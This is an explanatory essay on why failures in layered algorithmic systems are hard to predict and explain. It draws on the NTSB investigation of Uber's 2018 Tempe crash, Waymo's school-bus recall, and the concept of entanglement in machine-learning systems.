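# Why failures in layered black-box algorithms are hard to predict and explain

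## What makes a layered algorithmic system opaque?

A layered system is one in which the output of one algorithm, rule or person is the input of another. Much everyday automation is layered. In a self-driving car, sensor readings pass through several programs before the brakes respond. On a stock exchange, trading firms' programs issue orders in response to one another's orders, and a company's chatbot may combine a language model from one supplier with filters from another. Engineers call a part of such a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but its workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Opacity is a wider condition, and it depends on the person. A system is opaque to anyone who cannot trace its behaviour to understandable reasons, so a car's braking program may be clear to the engineer who wrote it but opaque to the owner, the police and the engineer's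 successor.

Opacity matters most after a failure, when someone has to explain what went wrong. Experts who studied unexplained acceleration in Toyota cars, or the sudden fall of US share prices in the 2010 Flash Crash, reached conflicting conclusions. Their accounts were post-hoc explanations, meaning that they were produced after the event by a procedure separate from the one that made the decision. An accident report is another example. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term more narrowly. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) describes this narrower kind as a secondary procedure that approximates or summarises a trained model's behaviour in terms a person can interpret. In both senses, the explanation and the decision come from different procedures, so they can disagree, and someone has to check the explanation against the decision.

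### The layers of one car

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good example because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, documented its software in unusual detail. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the system roughly as follows.

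The bottom layer consisted of sensors: a lidar on the roof (which measures distance with laser pulses), eight radars, and a ring of cameras. A unit supplied by Velodyne, the lidar's manufacturer, processed the lidar signal before it reached Uber's programs, and the radars had their own processors.

Uber's perception software then combined the three streams and labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or, if unknown, "other". Engineers rarely write such classifiers by hand. They collect labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels. The resulting model has no line of code that defines what a cyclist looks like.

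The software then predicted each object's path. It assigned a goal based on the object's label (a vehicle in a lane would continue along the lane) and used the label and the object's earlier positions to generate several possible trajectories. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated its current position as fixed. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so an unstable label from the classifier left the predictor without the object's history. Neither the classifier's error rate nor the predictor's code would reveal this kind of dependence on its own.

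The layer above these was a set of rules that a person can read and quote. For example, the rules defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sharper change in deceleration than a second threshold allowed. In an emergency, the system held back its planned braking for one second. Surrounding software checked the car's position against a map, recorded data and carried commands to Volvo's hardware. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was on, partly because the two makers' radars used the same frequencies and partly because Volvo's brake module had no way to rank competing commands from two systems.

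The last layer was a human operator in the driver's seat, whom Uber expected to brake in an emergency. In today's driverless taxis, the human layer is remote. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They advise, but they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Advice alone can still cause trouble, as in a case that NTSB investigators described. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent remote assistance a question about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which had questioned seven companies about remote staff, argued that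 the case cast doubt on all seven companies' claim that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

### Deterministic, predictable, explainable

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) points out that the "black box problem" is several problems, including opacity and unpredictability. People confuse three properties in particular. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, predictable if a person can say beforehand what the output will be, and explainable if a person can say afterwards why the system produced it.

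A well-known arithmetic puzzle shows how little the first property guarantees. The rule is to halve a positive whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and to repeat this until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches numbers as high as 9,232. The rule is deterministic, so everyone who starts at 27 will write down the same list. But mathematicians have not proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and they know no general shortcut for finding the number of steps, so predicting it means doing the whole calculation. The finished list shows how each step follows from the rule, but not why the sequence from 27 is so different from the sequences from 26 and 28.

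A car's behavior is harder to predict than the puzzle's in one respect, because an engineer cannot run the car's program in advance on a street scene that has not happened yet. Uber's software also prioritized some detections partly by how recent they were, so repeating an input exactly would require the same timing as well as the same scene.

Being able to predict a system's behaviour is also different from being able to explain it. A tester who has shown a classifier the same photograph fifty times can predict the label without knowing why the classifier chooses it. A mechanic can explain a burst tyre by the nail in it, though no one could have predicted the day it would burst. An algorithm's behaviour may therefore be unpredictable, but an investigator could still be able to explain it later.

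### Four sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell set out three sources of opacity in algorithms, and much of the later literature uses her list. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that she separated them because each calls for a different remedy.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company or a state may conceal how a system works to protect itself or its trade, and sometimes to deceive. The remedy is disclosure, although *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that secrecy can be hard to undo and that in some cases nobody may want it undone. Self-driving cars are an example where the obstacle was not technical. According to Senator Markey's office, the public was largely unaware before the office's 2026 investigation that the companies still relied on remote human workers.

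Lack of technical skill also makes a system opaque. A judge or a crash victim's family will usually need a specialist's help to read the code. But *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that some people who are competent to understand a model's workings in principle still cannot do so in practice, because the model has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through.

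Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the learned model itself. She described it, in a passage that *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes, as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". High dimensionality means that very many variables vary at once. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the model's error in combination with all the other weights, whether or not the weight stands for anything a person could name. Someone who asks why a classifier mistook a bicycle for a car wants an answer such as "the bags on the handlebars changed its outline", but the model doesn't store an explanation of that kind. Even an expert with full access to the weights has this difficulty, though to a lesser degree than other people. The mismatch is tied to what makes these models useful, since they find patterns across more variables than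 people can hold in mind.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people often overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose substantial information about even the most technically opaque model. That seems partly right. A company can publish its training data, its test results and the rules around the model without being able to explain a single output, and an investigator may need that material more than an explanation. Technical opacity remains a problem, but it is a poor reason for releasing nothing.

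*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) notes that Burrell was writing mainly about models, and extends her list to whole decision processes. A stack of components has a fourth source of opacity: no single person or firm sees all of it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) observes that each party typically sees only the components it manages, and gives the hypothetical example of an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The exchange ends with a formal report, although the employee was experiencing ordinary stress. The outside service handled a request and returned a prediction, the language model's supplier had no part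 in that prediction, and the employee sees only the reply.

Publishing one component does not make the whole system transparent. Neumann and Singh point out that a model may have open weights, which anyone can inspect, while the software around it stays a black box. Testing the finished application as a whole avoids having to examine each component in the chain, but it doesn't show how the application produces its outputs. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same pattern in system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model before a user types anything. Each company in a supply chain can see only the instructions that it added itself. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), every boundary between organisations also brings proprietary limits and gaps in documentation.

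This fourth source overlaps with secrecy, since contracts and trade secrets often mark the boundaries between companies, but it can exist without secrecy. Even if Velodyne, Volvo and Uber had each been entirely frank about their own components, the knowledge would have stayed divided among them unless someone had the job of collecting the three accounts, lining up their records in time and working out what passed between the components.

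### Four levels of explanation

"Why did it fail?" can ask for at least four things:

- what happened, in order and with times;
- which design rule or component produced it;
- why the learned model gave the output it gave;
- why the organisation allowed it.

In the school bus case, the car's software prompted an agent, the agent answered wrongly, and the car started moving again. This sequence establishes what happened and shows that the agent's reply released the car. Explaining why the software referred the question to a person at all, when the stop arms were out, requires examining the software and perhaps a learned model inside it. Explaining why one mistaken word was enough to send the car past the bus requires examining Waymo's design choices, its training of agents and its checks on them. The evidence is spread across vehicle logs, source code, model weights and company files, and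 an investigator may obtain only some of it.

An inquiry can therefore explain a failure at one level but not at another. NTSB investigators found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was an operator distracted by her phone, and they listed the company's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. That finding concerns people and an organisation, and it would stand even if no one ever explained any of the classifier's outputs. Conversely, a researcher might show exactly how a model came to mislabel an image without explaining why a company put that model on the road.

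### The strong claim

In August 2018, five months after the Tempe crash, the Guardian published *Franken-algorithms* by the journalist Andrew Smith. Smith used Tempe, Toyota and the Flash Crash to argue that failures of this kind may be impossible to explain. He wrote that older algorithms do what their programmers specified, and a skilled coder can in principle examine them. Once an algorithm learns from its surroundings, he argued, nobody knows with certainty what its rules are or how it will interact with other algorithms.

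Ellen Ullman, who has programmed since the 1970s and writes about the craft, told Smith that companies release software into "a code universe which no one can fully understand", where each program calls on libraries and operating systems that other people wrote. The historian of science George Dyson said that people wrongly assume a deterministic system is predictable and a predictable one is controllable. Neil Johnson, a physicist who studies complex systems, argued that a firm may know every small rule it uses and still be unable to foresee what billions of such rules do together. Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, said the number of internal choices is so large that the route to a decision "may not be something we can ever recreate". Smith wrote that the algorithms in the Tempe case had wavered in categorising the pedestrian. He asked whether the cause was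 poor programming, too little training or hubris about the technology, and wrote that "the real problem is that we may never know".

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, told a system safety mailing list in *Unpredictable Code* (2018) that Smith's essay was worth reading but contained little that was new. He also corrected Smith's description of TLA+ as a programming language that allows proof that software has no bugs. Ladkin wrote that TLA+ is a language for specifying algorithms, and that it allows proof that an algorithm meets its specification. The distinction also matters for explaining failures, because a program can meet its specification exactly and still cause a disaster if the specification left something out.

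The essay's claims vary in strength and need different evidence. Dyson's point about determinism is sound, as the arithmetic puzzle shows, though it fits poorly with Smith's own statement that fixed algorithms are predictable in principle. Ullman's claim concerns full understanding of everything a program depends on, which an investigator of one crash may not need. Spafford's claim depends heavily on what the system recorded at the time. Smith's worry about algorithms that keep learning has to be checked case by case, because engineers can fix a learned model's weights before release and leave them unchanged until the next update. Uber's XC90 test cars all ran the same system at the time of the crash, and the NTSB could identify the software on the crashed car by its version number.

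"We may never know" is the hardest to interpret because it does not specify a level. It could mean that we may never understand the classifier's weights, which could be true even if we had a complete timeline of the crash and a full list of the design rules that applied. But if it means that we may never know why the car did not stop, it is a prediction that an investigation could prove wrong.

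## What did it take to explain two self-driving car failures?

Investigators found out why Uber's car failed to stop in Tempe. The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash and more than a year after Smith wrote that we may never know. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains the car's behaviour almost to the tenth of a second and names the design rules that produced it. The one question it left open was why the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

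When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, the company identified a cause within weeks and repaired it, but the cars continued to pass stopped buses.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 on North Mill Avenue, a road with street lighting and a 45 mph limit. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the northbound lanes on foot, away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The Volvo was on the second lap of a test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Investigators built this timeline from the data that the car recorded:

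| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; speed about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
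| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alert sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time the software changed her label, it lost her earlier positions, so just after a change it treated her as standing still. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left-hand lane. It switched between these two wrong predictions, and for more than four seconds neither placed her in the Volvo's path.

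The woman was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have avoided a stationary object, but she was also walking to the right. The plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later, so the software registered an emergency and the one-second hold on braking began. When the hold ended, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard just to soften the impact. Because it gave no alert when the hold began, the operator was warned only 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

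The Volvo slowed from almost 45 mph to 43 mph before the emergency for a right turn on its planned route. In the speed record, this could be mistaken for a reaction to the pedestrian.

### Why each rule looked sensible

Uber told investigators that it held back braking because of false alarms. Software under development often detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for each one endangers the traffic behind it. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they make Uber's worry understandable. A one-second pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system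 under development. It was more critical of combining the pause with the rule against braking to soften a crash.

Uber's reason for disregarding an object's history is less clear, because the NTSB describes the rule but doesn't say why Uber adopted it. One plausible reason is that a new label may mean the sensors have picked up a different object, and combining two objects' positions into one track would produce a false speed and direction.

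The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, who have no typical destination. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, which it did not do in Tempe.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of the conflicts over radar frequencies and brake commands, and relied on the operator instead. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. The second person's job had been to note unusual events, which a new tablet made easier, and needing only one person per car let Uber run more cars. Both decisions left more of the risk with one operator, and the hold on braking also depended on that operator watching the road.

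After the crash, Uber removed the hold and reported no rise in false alarms. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result does not show that the hold was unnecessary at 45 mph. Uber resolved the conflicts with Volvo's system by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. Volvo's braking was active when tests resumed in December 2018.

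Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators' training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He wrote this with the whole timeline in front of him, whereas an engineer in 2017 would have had to think of a wavering label, a lost track and an inattentive operator together. But anyone reviewing the design could have listed the missing jaywalking goal as a gap beforehand.

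### The evidence, and who held it

Most of the evidence came from Uber. The company gave the NTSB a data set that ran from the preparations in its garage to the crash, including about 39 minutes on public roads. According to the NTSB's technical report, Uber also produced a playback of the sensor output at the investigators' request, and Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the group that examined the automation. Investigators therefore had help from people who knew the software, but they also depended on the company they were investigating.

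Investigators could check part of the data Uber gave them. Volvo's control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, which agreed with Uber's record of how the car moved. The investigators had no second source for the labels and predicted paths.

Investigators needed several independent records to establish what the operator was doing. She said that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the driving system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and that she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but records the Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been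 playing a television show throughout the trip.

The operator could have seen the pedestrian from farther away than the car's video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before the impact, which can make the crash look unavoidable. Four days later, police and NTSB investigators went back at ten in the evening. An officer in dark clothing stood in the road with a bicycle, and a second officer, driving the Volvo towards the spot at 5 mph, could see the first officer from 637 feet away. The second officer knew where to look, so that distance is probably an overestimate of what the operator could have managed. From the shape of the road and the car's braking performance, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

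### Would another system have stopped?

Volvo simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. Its engineers knew the car's position and speed but not the woman's exact movement, so they ran 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the car detected that she was on a collision path at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

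The model assumed perfect sensors, which matters on a road at night, and Volvo was testing its own product. The system could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when braking would have begun. But tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, support the same conclusion. Thatcham repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

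Uber itself ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Among other changes, the new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer held back braking. The result suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which were necessary.

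By a rough calculation, removing only the one-second hold from Uber's software would not have prevented the collision. Uber's limits let braking increase by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7, so going from no braking to the maximum took 1.4 seconds. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. This agrees with the NTSB's finding that, by then, avoiding the collision required harder braking than Uber allowed. If Uber had also permitted braking to soften a crash, the car would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. The four seconds lost earlier to wrong predictions contributed more to the collision than the hold did.

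### What the NTSB called the cause

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the distracted operator first. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributes all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors are the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

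The statement does not mention the classifier or the hold on braking. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will fail, and that the danger depends on whether something else catches the failure. The agency's job of preventing further accidents also shapes which factor it puts first, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil actions for damages. Working from the same timeline, a court dividing liability or an engineer repairing the predictor could reasonably put another factor first.

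Much of the inquiry examined Uber itself. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. Uber knew that some operators broke its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at footage of this operator before the crash, and the company said that its spot checks were infrequent.

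### The unanswered question about the classifier

The investigation did very well on three of the four levels of explanation. It established what happened, except for one small detail. A communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowing had started before the operator took the wheel. The investigation also identified the design rules through which an unstable label led to a collision, and it explained why the organisation had let one poorly supervised person act as the last safeguard.

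The NTSB investigation did not establish why the learned part of the system gave the outputs it gave. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers. That explains the system's prediction of her path better than it explains the label. The NTSB also describes how the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it continuously labelled as a pedestrian, which implies that it could apply that label to people away from crosswalks. The NTSB treats the failure to classify her and the missing jaywalking goal as separate limitations, and says of the first only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. Neither that difficulty nor her distance from a crosswalk explains why the label changed from vehicle to other, back to vehicle, and then to bicycle.

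Uber may have trained its classifier on too few examples that resembled a person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side at night. This is a guess, but Uber could have tested it. The company still had the sensor data and, as its September 2018 run shows, could feed them through its software. Engineers could have removed the bicycle from the data and run them through the version that was on the road that night, or searched the training examples for people walking with bicycles. Such tests might have identified the features that mattered without a complete account of the model's weights. NTSB's technical report describes no test of this kind, so the question remains open, and nobody has shown that it can't be answered.

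Uber fixed the car without knowing the answer. After it made the predictor keep an object's history when the label changed, an unstable classifier could do much less harm.

The 20 months the investigation took are also weak evidence of opacity. The NTSB doesn't say how it spent that time, but some dates are on record. Investigators observed the site within four days. Uber's new run used software from September 2018, six months after the crash. Uber presented its plans for a safety management system in May 2019, and the NTSB was checking state regulations in June. The later dates concern Uber's organisation and government oversight, and there is no sign in the record that difficulty analysing the classifier delayed the report.

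### Waymo's explanation for the school buses

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and mid-November. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student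 who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature meant to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had been in place for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

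The old feature had not changed, but it worked badly once the predictions feeding it did. Engineers call this sort of dependence entanglement.

Waymo moved quickly. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault was on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo filed the recall, all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the new software. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers".

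This account is good at the level of design rules, because it names a feature, a change and a date, and describes how they interacted. But it doesn't explain why the new prediction method treated a stationary Waymo as an obstacle to a bus that was not trying to move, or why tests before the release missed the behaviour. Waymo also wrote the account itself and submitted it on NHTSA's form. In Tempe, the company involved also supplied the data, but outsiders wrote the explanation.

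### Checking the cause against the dates

Waymo claims in its filing that the behaviour appeared only with the August software release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reports six cases that Atlanta's public schools had recorded since May, the latest on 11 November. The newspaper does not date each case, but if the count begins with one in May, as its wording implies, that case happened about three months before the release that Waymo blames.

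The early date means that Waymo's explanation cannot cover every incident, though it may still be correct for some. Waymo's figures also support this. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By then, Austin and Atlanta had together reported about 25 incidents. Some of those may not have led to a citation, so the two counts are not exactly comparable, but many of the incidents had no published explanation.

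The incidents also looked different. In the Atlanta videos, a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get round a bus. In the remaining scenes it slowed or stopped briefly and then continued, which closely fits the mechanism in the recall filing. Crossing the line looks more like how the car would handle a parked vehicle, although only Waymo's logs could show which calculation caused it.

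In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, The Robot Report noted, the Austin school district complained that five of its 19 incidents had happened after the company assured it that updates would solve the problem. Installation had finished only three days before the letter, so some of those cars may not yet have had the update. By 1 December, Waymo had received its twentieth citation of the school year, a district spokesman told CBS News. He stressed that this was after the announced fix, so a delay in installation doesn't explain it.

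The Austin incident, in which a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus had no active signals, happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also describes what the surrounding traffic did. The Waymo, with nobody on board, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and another drove past on the Waymo's side of the road before the assistant replied. When the Waymo moved off, the car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

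The Waymo had stopped correctly and moved after a person answered a question from its software, so this doesn't look like the fault in the recall. The reason the software sent the question is not public. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted it, but the NTSB's preliminary account gives the order of events without claiming that one caused the other, and it leaves the probable cause open.

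The NTSB is also examining an incident in Austin two days later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that NTSB investigators asked more questions after another incident on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

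### A repair as a test of an explanation

An explanation of a failure implies a prediction. If the feature for making way caused the cars to pass buses, then correcting it should end those violations, as long as nothing else causes them. Every repair therefore tests the explanation behind it, often more severely than an argument could, because the violations might continue after the repair.

A recurrence alone doesn't identify what went wrong. Waymo's engineers may have named the wrong cause, or named the right one but corrected it in most situations rather than all. A second cause may produce the same outward behaviour, as the January incident suggests. The repair can also introduce a new fault. To tell these apart, investigators need the log of each later incident. If the software again calculated that it was impeding a priority vehicle and drove on for that reason, the fix was incomplete.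 If it made no such calculation, something else caused the car to move. If the logs of the 12 cited incidents also lacked that calculation, Waymo's original explanation was wrong, which seems the least likely outcome given how specific Waymo's account is.

It is also hard to tell why a repair worked when it included several changes. Waymo's November release corrected the feature and, according to the company, made other improvements to behaviour around stopped school buses. If the violations had stopped at once, nobody outside Waymo could have told which change had stopped them. Uber's run with its September 2018 software has the same weakness. A cleaner test would replay the recorded encounters through the faulty release, confirm that the cars drive on, and then repeat the run with only that feature changed.

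NHTSA's finding compares counts of incidents rather than rates. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year had passed since the fix when the query opened. Most incidents could fall in that longer period even if each encounter with a bus had become much safer. The count does show that violations continued after the fix. We can't judge the earlier claim of better-than-human performance without knowing how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses and how often human drivers pass them.

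Waymo's reply deserves to be taken seriously for a similar reason. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. At that rate, about one week in five would have had no citations by chance. But there would have been about 30 from April to early November, even leaving out a long summer holiday, so having none in that period would be strong evidence that something improved.

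But citations are an imperfect measure of what the cars do, because a camera or an officer has to record the event and a city has to act on it. The first event in Waymo's own chronology, on 22 September 2025, brought no citation. Waymo found it by monitoring its fleet. The company could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how many such events it has found this way since March.

Waymo kept its cars running, so its repair and the explanation behind it were tested beside buses with children getting on and off. The Austin school district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road at those times until it had finished the updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had agreed, and the district told CBS News that Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*,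 Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating once there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and mentions putting safety drivers in the cars as another option.

NHTSA has not yet published a conclusion about what caused the later incidents. Its new query is meant to identify those causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. When the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026, the trade publication School Bus Fleet wrote that a detailed report would take one to two years.

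## Why do layered systems fail in ways nobody predicted?

In its school bus recall, Waymo blamed an old feature and a new prediction method that worked badly together. Engineers usually design, test and improve components separately, so a fault like this can pass all their checks because it arises only when one component's output doesn't suit the next component.

### A corrected sensor that causes a crash

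Suppose a car travelling at 37 mph has to start braking 20 metres from an obstacle to stop in time. Its detector reads every distance 2 metres short. Engineers tuned the planner, the program that decides when to brake, by trial on a test track, and found that the car stopped safely if it braked at a reading of 18 metres. This works because the true distance is then 20 metres, but the engineers may never have learned that the detector was wrong.

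Another team then corrects the detector. A reading of 18 metres now means the obstacle is 18 metres away, but the planner hasn't changed, so it brakes 2 metres too late. If the brakes decelerate the car at 7 metres per second squared, it is still going about 12 mph when it reaches the obstacle.

| Detector | Planner brakes at a reading of | True distance when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
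| Reads 2 m short | 18 m | 20 m | Stops in time |
| Corrected | 18 m | 18 m | Hits the obstacle |
| Corrected | 20 m | 20 m | Stops in time |
| Reads 2 m short | 20 m | 22 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |

Each team's own tests would pass, because the detector is more accurate than before and the planner still brakes at the reading its engineers chose. Only a test of the whole car would catch the problem.

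An investigator might look for the faulty component with a counterfactual test, checking whether the failure would still have happened if one factor had been different. Either restoring the old detector or retuning the planner to 20 metres prevents the failure. The crash depends on the combination, so neither component alone is the faulty one.

### How components come to depend on one another

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes a similar example in which a model takes a miscalibrated signal as input. Training has probably fitted the model to the error, so if someone quietly corrects the signal, the model's behaviour suddenly changes. Learned components are especially prone to this because training uses whatever regularities the data contain, including another component's mistakes, without recording that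 it has done so.

This is another case of entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The phrase exaggerates, since many changes do no noticeable harm, but an engineer cannot tell which changes are harmless by examining only the changed component. Entanglement also affects systems that combine several models' answers. These systems often work well because the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if that model's remaining mistakes coincide with the others'.

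Engineers sometimes deliberately make one model depend on another. For example, a company might have a model that predicts delivery times in cities. When it needs predictions for villages, its engineers train a small second model to adjust the city prediction. Later they add a third to adjust the village prediction for winter. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a correction cascade. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so improving the city model can make both corrections less accurate. Eventually the company may be unable to improve any single component without making the whole system worse. It can avoid this by training the original model to distinguish the cases, or by building a separate model.

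The team that corrected the car's detector could have consulted the planner's engineers, but the owners of a model with undeclared consumers don't know whom to consult. Undeclared consumers are programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, a model may write its predictions to a shared file, and another team in the company may start using them in its own program. Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to a model's predictions, because engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal. They also noted that programmers had good automatic tools for finding which code depends on which other code, but far fewer for finding which data feed which model.

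Dependence can also arise through the outside world. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own training data, for example by choosing which articles to show and then learning from the clicks. Hidden feedback loops connect systems that exchange no data. On a shopping page, one program may select the products and another the reviews. Improving the first changes what customers click on, which changes the behaviour of the second. Sculley and colleagues also describe two investment companies whose models each respond to price changes caused by the other's trades, as trading programs did on a large scale in the Flash Crash. Even a complete diagram of either company's software would not include the loop.

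### Experiments with better components

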